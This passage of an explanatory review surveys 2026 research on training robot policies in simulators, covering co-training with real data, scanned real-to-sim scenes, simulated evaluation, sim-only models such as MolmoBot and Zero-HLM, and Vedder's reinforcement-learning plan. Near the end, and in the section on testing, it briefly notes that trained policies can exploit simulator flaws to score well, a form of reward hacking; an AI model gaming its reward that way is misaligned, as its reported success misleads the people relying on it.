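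Another approach, used in *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026), is to keep all the data but learn only certain things from it. Many robot policies produce a movement by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. The early stages determine the general path, such as which side of the block to go round, and the late stages determine the fine details. A simulator may get the path right but the moment of contact wrong, so the method trains on poorer data only at the stages where those data agree with good data.

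On a large collection of recordings from many kinds of robot, the method beat ordinary co-training by up to 33%. It also kept improving as more of the collection was added, while ordinary co-training levelled off. This is only indirect evidence about simulators, since the comparison used recordings of mixed quality instead of simulated data. Together with the results on choosing demonstrations, it suggests that the plateau comes partly from the training method. Both methods still need real data, which they use to select what to learn from the rest.

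### Training in stages

Engineers can also train a policy on simulated data and then fine-tune it on real data. For the pushing task, Wei's team found that mixing the two kinds of data worked better. In *ComSim* (2026), a policy that learned from ten real demonstrations succeeded in 47 of 180 trials across six tests. Pretraining it on 200 simulated demonstrations raised this to 58, but adding ten more real demonstrations instead raised it to 107. For tasks like these, which include shaking a bottle and moving a playing card, a few more minutes of steering the robot would have helped more than the simulated data.

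*Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), which also used recordings of people, reported the opposite result on training order. Pretraining on the simulated and human data, then fine-tuning on 80 real demonstrations, led to success in 15 of 20 trials (75%), compared with 11 of 20 (55%) when all the data was mixed in one stage. That difference could easily be due to chance. But a real effect is also plausible, because people do tasks with different movements from a robot's. It may help the robot to learn from them what the world looks like and leave learning the movements to the last stage.

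Real data can also be used to improve the simulator instead of to train the policy directly. ANYmal's engineers learned a motor model from four minutes of recordings, and Swift's engineers added the measured errors of a real drone. Real images can likewise be used to train a network that makes simulated video look more like the real camera's. In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this for a robot hand that picks objects off a moving conveyor belt and sorts them by colour. A policy trained on 25 real demonstrations and 75 simulated ones, with the simulated video altered by the network, succeeded in 17 of 24 trials, compared with 16 for a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations.

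### From a real room to a simulator and back

Engineers who correct enough of a simulator in this way end up with a copy of one particular place. In real-to-sim-to-real training, they build the copy deliberately, by scanning a real scene into a simulator, training a policy there and returning it to the real scene. World Labs, a company that develops world models for generating 3D scenes, bought the robotics company SceniX in July 2026 for its work on this. (World Labs has since announced that it is joining the chipmaker AMD, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights* page.) World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the process roughly as follows:

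1. Record the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task.
2. Reconstruct all of this as a simulation, with modelling techniques that suit the task. A cable that bends needs a different technique from a rigid box.
3. Play one fixed sequence of actions on the real robot and in the simulator, and compare how the objects move and what the cameras record.
4. Vary the layout, clutter, lighting, physics and camera position, and train a policy across all the variations.
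5. Test the policy in the simulator, create more practice for the situations in which it fails, and then run it on the real robot.

The third step is a check that Maddukuri's team did not need, because their digital cousins only had to resemble the real kitchen. The fourth is domain randomisation, but it starts from a measured scene.

World Labs reports that five policies with no real training data each ran for an hour without failure or human help. One routed a power cord around a refrigerator, and another moved test tubes. The cord task is impressive because flexible cables were long among the hardest things to simulate. But the company does not report how many attempts the robots made in the hour, so we can't compare their reliability with that of robots that learned from real data. As with ANYmal, the policies learned only in simulation, but real data went into building the simulator,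 in this case measurements and demonstrations.

Other groups have measured what happens when they add real demonstrations to a scanned simulation. Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSim*, scanned a room with a laser and a camera, and trained a humanoid to take objects such as a plug out of a deep bin. They gave it up to three attempts in each of 20 trials:

| Training data | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
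|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 60% | 75% |
| 35 real demonstrations only | 70% | 70% |
| Both | 75% | 95% |

The mixture helped most with recovering from failed attempts. This ability probably came from the simulated data, in which the program often moved the object just as the gripper reached it, forcing the arm to adjust. When a person moved the object in the same way during tests on the real robot, a policy trained with such movements succeeded at the first attempt in 60% of trials, compared with 25% for a policy trained without them. Operators could also move objects this way when training on a real robot, but doing so thousands of times would be tedious.

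*SimFoundry*, by Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, builds its simulator from a single video of a scene. On two of its three comparison tasks, storing a marker and putting away rubbish, co-training on simulated and real data succeeded 92% of the time, while training on either alone succeeded no more than 60% of the time. This is good support for claim (c), that a mixture does better than either kind of experience alone. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), however, mixed training did worse than simulation alone.

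To test how accurate a simulator has to be, Liu and colleagues built an accurate one of their conveyor belt, with measured weights and controllers fitted to the real arm's recorded responses, and a rougher one based on tape measurements and nominal settings. In each simulator, they generated one dataset of demonstrations by adapting human movements and another with a planning program. They then combined each of the four datasets with 100 real demonstrations.

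Training on real data alone gave a success rate of 52%, and adding accurate simulation with human-like movements raised it to 86%. On average, simulator accuracy added 18 percentage points and human-like movement added 10. The company's own pretrained model reached 90% with the same mixture, at least as good as its result with 1,000 real demonstrations. With 50 trials per policy, many of the differences are within the margin of error. The accurate simulator also had both better images and better physics, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

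One of the robot's recoveries supports the idea that simulated data fills gaps in the real data. The robot approached an object much as a person would, missed it, and then chased it along the belt with a fast, direct movement typical of the planning program. The operators had discarded their own failed attempts, so the real data contained few examples of what to do after a miss. Movements learned from simulated data are more likely to work on the real robot if the simulator is more accurate.

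### Testing policies in simulation

A team training a robot policy saves many versions and has to find out which is best, but real trials are slow. With 100 trials, a policy that succeeds half the time will usually score between 40% and 60%, which is too imprecise to detect a small improvement. With 2,000 trials, the range is about 48% to 52%, but hardly anyone can run that many real trials for every version.

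World Labs tested several policies that pass a cube from one robot arm to the other, running 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones for each version of each policy. The policies that did better in the simulator also did better on the real robot, and they failed in similar parts of the work area in both. World Labs points out that a simulator used for testing has to rank the policies correctly but doesn't have to reproduce their real success rates.

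Ranawaka and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real success rates. In one example, DreamZero succeeded 28% of the time in the simulator and 16% on the real robot. The simulator is accurate enough for choosing between a good policy and a bad one, but it would not be accurate enough for a customer who needs to know whether a robot will succeed 97% of the time.

The simulator can also be a world model. *WorldGym* starts from a single real camera image, generates video of how the scene would respond to the policy's actions, and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot succeeded. These success rates also correlate strongly with real ones, and nobody has to build a 3D scene. But if the video model tends to show grippers holding on to objects that would slip in reality, *WorldGym* will overrate policies with a weak grip.

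A simulated test is least trustworthy for a policy trained in the same simulator, because the policy may have learned to exploit that simulator's mistakes. Developers can reduce this risk by testing in a simulator that someone else built and saving their limited real trials for the few policies that do best.

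## Robots trained only in simulation, 2025 and 2026

Co-training assumes that some real demonstrations are worth collecting. Robots had been learning to walk without them for years, but in 2025 there was still little evidence that they could learn to handle objects that way. *MolmoBot* (2026), an announcement by the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, describes the limits of earlier attempts. GraspVLA learned from simulated data alone, but only to grasp objects, with one type of arm and a fixed camera. InternVLA worked on a real robot, but only after further training in a simulated copy of the test scene. For its own model, also called MolmoBot, the institute tried to replace real robot data with a large quantity and variety of simulated data.

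### Practice in generated houses

*MolmoB0T* (2026), the paper on the model, explains how the team produced the training data and used it:

1. A program picks one of more than 200,000 ready-made simulated houses and adds objects for the task, such as a mug and a bowl.
2. It draws random lighting, surface textures, friction, weights and starting joint angles. It also moves the cameras. The one on the robot's wrist shifts by a centimetre or two, while the other can stand anywhere around the table as long as the gripper and the objects are in view.
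3. A planning program goes through a list of stable grips for the object and rejects those that would hit something or that the arm can't reach. It then moves the arm through fixed stages, such as approaching, gripping, lifting and lowering.
4. The program disturbs these movements slightly, by up to 2 cm. If the arm misses or drops the object, the planner starts again, up to three times. Only runs that end in success go into the dataset, but they include the mistakes and retries along the way.
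5. Molmo2, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, learns to imitate the runs from camera images, joint angles and a written instruction. Its vision encoder, the part that processes images, stays frozen, which means that training doesn't change it.

The retries gave the policy examples of recovering from a bad grip, and the team weighted them three times as heavily as ordinary moments in training. The team also froze the encoder so it would keep what it had learned from real images and not adapt to the look of the simulator.

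The dataset contains 1.7 million runs, or trajectories, by two kinds of robot. These total 5,704 hours and took about 6,500 hours of graphics processor time to produce, so each processor generated slightly less than one hour of robot experience per hour. This is much slower than Zakka's block-lifting run, which ran at 780 times real time. About half of the processor time went on preparing scenes, and the program discarded every failed run. The data still cost only $2 to $5 an hour, compared with Wing VC's estimate of more than $100 for teleoperation.

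### What the comparison with real data isolates

The team tested MolmoBot on a real Franka arm in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office, with 30 trials in each. The arm had to put one object into or onto another, such as a banana into a basket. The team compared MolmoBot with π0 and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, which had been trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data and then on DROID, a public collection of recordings from this type of arm.

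| Policy | Training data | Kitchen | Other three rooms | All 120 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 70% | 82% | 79.2% |
| Copy of π0's architecture | Simulated | 53% | 44% | 46.7% |
| π0.5 | Real | 63% | 31% | 39.2% |
| π0 | Real | 20% | 6% | 9.2% |

MolmoBot succeeded twice as often as π0.5, but it also has a different network, so the team trained an exact copy of π0's architecture on the simulated data. The copy succeeded in 56 trials (about 47%) and the original π0 in 11. Because they share the same architecture, most of this difference must come from the data. The further rise to MolmoBot's 79% comes from its different network and training method. The copy's lead over π0.5, which succeeded in 47 trials, could easily be chance.

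This is strong evidence that the simulated dataset was better for these tests, but not that simulated data is better in general. Camera position explains part of the result. In DROID, the camera that views the scene is usually near the robot's left or right shoulder, and the kitchen was the only test room with that arrangement. There, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 30 trials and MolmoBot in 21. MolmoBot's large lead elsewhere is probably due in part to its practice with cameras in many positions. That helps anyone setting up a robot, but operators could also vary the camera's position while recording real data. The copy of π0 still beat the original in the kitchen, by 16 successes to 6.

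The simulated and real data also cover different tasks. For this arm, MolmoBot had about 4,800 hours of picking things up and putting them down, the same skills the tests required. DROID has 350 hours spread over 86 tasks, and π0.5 had also learned to tidy homes. Measuring how much the use of simulated data matters would require recording 4,800 real hours of the same few tasks. That would cost nearly half a million dollars, which is a better argument for the simulator than the success rates are.

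The team credits the variety of its data, but its smaller experiments on lifting objects only partly support this. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 demonstrations improved the real robot's performance. Adding more kinds of object helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot, and the number of different houses made little difference in simulation or on the real robot.

### Doors, and a second test in May

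MolmoBot did much worse at opening doors with a two-armed robot on wheels. In nine trials on three real doors, the robot grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. In simulation, a policy trained only for doors had opened 78% of them. Hardware faults affected five of the nine real trials, so the results are weak evidence of how good the policy was. The team also notes that two of the doors had the handle on the right, which was rare in the training data. On the third door, the robot grasped the handle every time.

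Eight weeks after announcing MolmoBot, Ai2 reported better results from MolmoAct 2, a model trained on real robot recordings. On five new tasks with a Franka arm, MolmoAct 2 averaged 87.1%, MolmoBot 48.4% and π0.5 45.2% (Ai2, *MolmoAct 2*, 2026). MolmoBot's earlier lead over π0.5 had almost disappeared. The paper *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports that MolmoBot put an apple on a plate in 13 of 15 trials but succeeded in only 11 of 30 on two more delicate tasks, putting a knife in a box and a small cube in the middle of a roll of tape. This fits the usual complaint that simulators are worst at precise contact. However, MolmoAct 2 also has a newer network with extra training in spatial reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of real data.

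### A humanoid in a scanned room

MolmoBot's simulated houses did not resemble the test rooms in particular. In October 2026, *Zero-HLM* took the opposite approach and rebuilt one real room for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot:

1. Someone photographs the room with a phone. A program turns the pictures into a 3D reconstruction that it can draw from any angle, and an AI agent builds a matching scene of solid furniture for the physics engine. The agent also sets weights and friction, and checks the result by opening the cabinet and dropping objects.
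2. People steer the simulated humanoid through each task 15 times.
3. The program changes the positions of the robot and objects, adapts one of the recorded movements to them, and runs it in the simulator. If the robot stops walking slightly off its mark, the program shifts the furniture by the same amount and tries again.
4. The program keeps the successful runs, between a quarter and a third of all attempts, and uses them to train a policy that starts from GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's pretrained model for humanoids.

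Building the scene took about seven hours and $23. The robot's three tasks were to walk to a table and put a banana in a basket; to squat, pick up a hat and put it on a cabinet; and to carry a basket of fruit to a stool, closing a cabinet door with its foot on the way. Each policy had 20 real trials per task.

| Demonstrations per task | Banana | Hat | Basket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 8 | 11 | 9 | 46.7% |
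| 100 simulated | 7 | 10 | 9 | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated | 12 | 15 | 13 | 66.7% |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 11 | 12 | 9 | 53.3% |

In the headline comparison, training on 800 simulated demonstrations gave a 66.7% success rate, while training on 100 real ones gave 46.7%. With only 100 simulated demonstrations, the rate was 43.3%, or 26 successes in 60 trials, compared with 28 for the real ones. In this room, then, a simulated demonstration was about as useful as a real one, which is impressive by itself, and the advantage came from having more of them. The simulator produced successful demonstrations only 1.8 times as fast as people did on the real robot, though it can run all night without an operator.

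The team then moved the robot's starting point, moved the objects or used different ones. Over 100 trials, the policy trained on simulated data succeeded 69% of the time, and the policy trained on real data 23%. But the simulated demonstrations had included these changes, while the real ones all came from the original arrangement. The result shows how easily a simulator can cover new arrangements, but it doesn't show that simulated data generalises better. Recording real demonstrations in the new positions would probably have closed much of the gap.

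Adding 100 real demonstrations to the 800 simulated ones unexpectedly lowered the success rate. A small follow-up experiment suggests that the images caused the drop. When the team mixed 25 real demonstrations with 25 simulated ones, the policy succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. They then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and replaced the simulated images with real ones, and the policy succeeded in all 10.

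### New arms and unfamiliar kitchens

The policies for MolmoBot's arm and the humanoid had both trained on simulated copies of those robots. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the robot as well. Its program generated arms with random joints and proportions, then discarded the more than 99% that collided with themselves or couldn't reach a normal grip. The policy trained on about a million simulated runs by about 800,000 of the remaining arms. It receives the position and axis of every joint as seen from each camera, so it can infer how an unfamiliar arm moves.

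The policy picked up an object and put it elsewhere in 13 of 20 trials on a real arm that it had never practised with. MolmoAct 2, which had trained on real recordings from that type of arm, succeeded in 7, and the other policies in none. The difference between 13 and 7 could be chance. But the policy also sometimes reached distant objects by stretching the arm's long last segment out level and then turning the gripper, which suggests that it had learned something about using the shape of an arm.

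Kitchens are a harder test, because the robot has to find things and drive to them. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) trained a two-armed robot on wheels with about 200,000 simulated runs of 35 chores. They then trained the policy further on recordings of its own behavior in other simulated homes, to give it practice with missed grasps and awkward parking positions. They scored policies with partial credit for each completed step. In a mock kitchen, the simulation-trained policy averaged 54.4%, compared with 67.8% for a version of π0.5 trained on 200 real demonstrations of each task in that kitchen. In a pantry and a real home, the π0.5 version fell to 21.3% and 29%, while the simulation-trained policy did about as well as it had in the mock kitchen.

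In this comparison, training on real demonstrations worked better in the room where people had recorded them, while training on simulated ones worked better elsewhere. No company could afford to collect 200 real demonstrations in every customer's kitchen, although doing so would solve the problem.

### Why other policies did worse

Other attempts at zero-shot transfer in 2026 had far lower success rates. Wang and colleagues' video-and-action model succeeded 35% of the time. In *AffordSim*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five policies on simulated data, and the best succeeded in 25% of real trials.

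| Study | Real tasks | Simulated demonstrations | Match with the real scene | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MolmoB0T* | Put one object in or on another | About 1.5 million for this arm | None | 79.2% of 120 |
| *Zero-HLM* | Walk, pick up, carry and place | 800 per task | Room scanned by phone | 66.7% of 60 |
| Wang and colleagues | Lift, open a drawer, place | About 800 per task | None | 35% of 40 |
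| Li and colleagues | Place, pour, hang up a mug | 300 per task | Background rebuilt from photographs | 25% of 40 |

With 40 trials each, the difference between 35% and 25% could easily be chance. The larger differences have several plausible causes. MolmoBot had hundreds of times more data than Wang's model, and most of its trials were simple placements. Wang's model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials each at lifting a banana and lifting a brick, but in only 2 of 10 each at opening a drawer and putting a strawberry in a bowl.

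Li and colleagues chose tasks that depend on where the robot grips the object. To hang a mug on a hook, for example, the robot has to hold the body of the mug and leave the handle free. Their best policy put a banana on a plate in 4 of 10 real trials, poured from a scoop in 3, put a cup on a shelf in 2 and hung up the mug in 1. In simulation, the same type of policy averaged 64% on these four tasks, so their difficulty explains only part of the low success rate in the real trials, and the reality gap probably explains the rest.

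A realistic background was not enough to close that gap. On the banana task, the most important variation was in the objects' positions. Without it, the best policy fell from 5 successes in 10 trials to 1. Training on positions somewhat beyond those in the test also seemed to help, though 10 trials per setting is very few.

Scanning the room may have helped the humanoid more because the scan reproduced the whole scene it walked through, including the furniture. When the team rendered the scene with ordinary computer graphics instead of from the photographs, success on the banana task fell from 7 of 20 to 3 of 20. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* avoids this problem by giving its policy the geometry of the scene instead of pictures. In two of its successful real trials, the arm recovered from a missed grasp. But a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would still need to get that geometry from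 its cameras.

### What "only in simulation" leaves in

All of these policies practised only in simulators, but they also learned from real-world data, and the largest source of it was the pretrained network. Molmo2 had learned from real images, video and text before it controlled a simulated arm, and Fan's policy and Baik and Lee's policy also start from networks trained on such data.

We can estimate how much pretraining matters by comparing different networks trained on the same simulated data. In Li and colleagues' real trials, two pretrained vision-language-action models had success rates of 25% and 23%, while three smaller policies had rates between 0% and 8%. *Zero-HLM* includes a similar comparison inside the simulator, where three pretrained models averaged between 59% and 70% and a policy trained from scratch for each task averaged 2.7%. That test has no reality gap, so pretraining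 seems to help networks learn the task itself, not only recognise real mugs. The pretrained networks are also larger, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

The humanoid's pretrained network had probably learned from real robots too. *Zero-HLM* starts from GR00T, and Ai2 describes real teleoperated recordings as still essential to NVIDIA's GR00T platform. The paper's title includes "without Real Robot Data", but "without *new* real robot data" would be more accurate. The title's wording fits MolmoBot better, since none of its policies trained on recordings from a real robot.

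Some teams also used measurements of the real world. The humanoid's team built its simulator from photographs of one room and separate scans of seven objects, and worked out the exact position of the robot's camera by moving the real robot's arms in front of it. Li and colleagues scanned 50 objects to match the ones on their table. Baik and Lee adjusted their simulator until the simulated joints and gripper moved like the real robot's. MolmoBot's team and Wang's team relied on random variation instead of matching their scenes to the real ones.

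People also had to show or tell the robots what to do. The humanoid's 2,400 basic demonstrations were all derived from 45 that people performed by steering it in the simulator, including closing the door with a foot. The team also asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to generate demonstrations from the same 45. It produced none for the basket task, and a policy trained on its demonstrations for the other two tasks succeeded in only 4 of 40 real trials. MolmoBot needed no human demonstrations, but engineers had to write the planner's stages for each kind of task. That is easy for putting a mug in a bowl and much harder for folding a shirt. MolmoBot's simulator couldn't represent a shirt anyway, because it handles only rigid and hinged objects.

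Finally, developers use real trials to choose between designs. MolmoBot's team compared policies that output the angle each joint should reach with policies that output how far each joint should move from its current position. The two kinds did equally well in simulation, but target angles worked much better on the real arm, and the Franka policies use them. For other choices, the simulator may be enough. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five policies that had no real data from its setup on the same 45 arrangements in a simulator and on a cheap real arm. All five did worse on the real arm, but their ranking stayed the same.

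None of this contradicts claim (a), which concerns only the policy's own practice. But a network that has learned from millions of photographs has had indirect contact with the physical world, so these robots' success is not evidence for claim (b), that general intelligence can arise without physical contact with the world.

### Vedder's plan

The policies above learned by imitating planners, people or earlier policies. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that imitation is only the first half of the job, and that simulators should provide the second half. The argument, from 2026, relies on the history of language models:

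- Language models first learned by imitating text. This made them broadly capable but unreliable, because imitation rewards a confident guess over an admission of ignorance, and a model that only observes has no need to learn what causes what.
- Reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and programming fixed much of this, because it scored models on whether their final answers were right.
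- Robot models are still at the imitation stage. When they fail, people step in and demonstrate the correct action, and it isn't feasible to do this for every new task.
- Therefore robots also need reinforcement learning on a large scale. Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that it will take place in physics engines rebuilt from real scenes, after pretraining by imitation.

The first half of this plan is already under way. Vedder points out that GPT-6 Astra, which was trained partly on first-person video and recordings of people steering robots, can control a robot in basic tasks without further training. In Fan and colleagues' simulated tests, it succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 65% for their specialised policy.

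Reinforcement learning in simulators has worked for teaching robots to walk since ANYmal. Lee cites the robotics company Figure, which trained a humanoid to walk in simulation in 2025 and ran the policy on the real robot without changes. World Labs is building a business around turning real scenes into simulations and transferring what is learned there back to the real world.

But the results of 2026 support this plan less than they seem to. MolmoBot, the humanoid and the policies of Li, Fan, and Baik and Lee show that simulators are a good source of demonstrations. None of them improved at handling objects by trial and error in a simulator, so they don't show that this works. A policy that copies a planner is unlikely to discover simulator flaws that the planner never used. Reinforcement learning, however, searches for whatever scores well, which in the past has included exploiting such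 flaws by riding boxes and preventing fireballs.

In *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, the software developer Andrew O'Shei (2026) makes a similar objection to research in which coding agents build simulators and write the rewards. A policy trained that way adapts to the assumptions of the simulation engine rather than to the friction, loose gears and sensor noise of real machines, so developers still have to check it on hardware. Rebuilding a real scene only partly helps, because a phone can record the shape of a cabinet but not how stiff its hinge is. The humanoid's agent had to infer such properties and test whether they looked plausible.

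The comparison with language models also has a weakness, because simulated contact lacks the exact rules that Lee credits for AI's progress in programming and mathematics. If Lee is right, Vedder's plan should work first for tasks with simple contact, and much later for tasks like hammering.

The plan also competes with Physical Intelligence's reinforcement learning on real robots, which is consistent with Levine's view that simulation is only a supplement. Training on real robots is slow, but it doesn't require a model of the hinge. Vedder is probably right if each new task takes weeks of this training, but if a few hours are enough, as they were for some precise movements, there may be little reason to rebuild every kitchen in a simulator.
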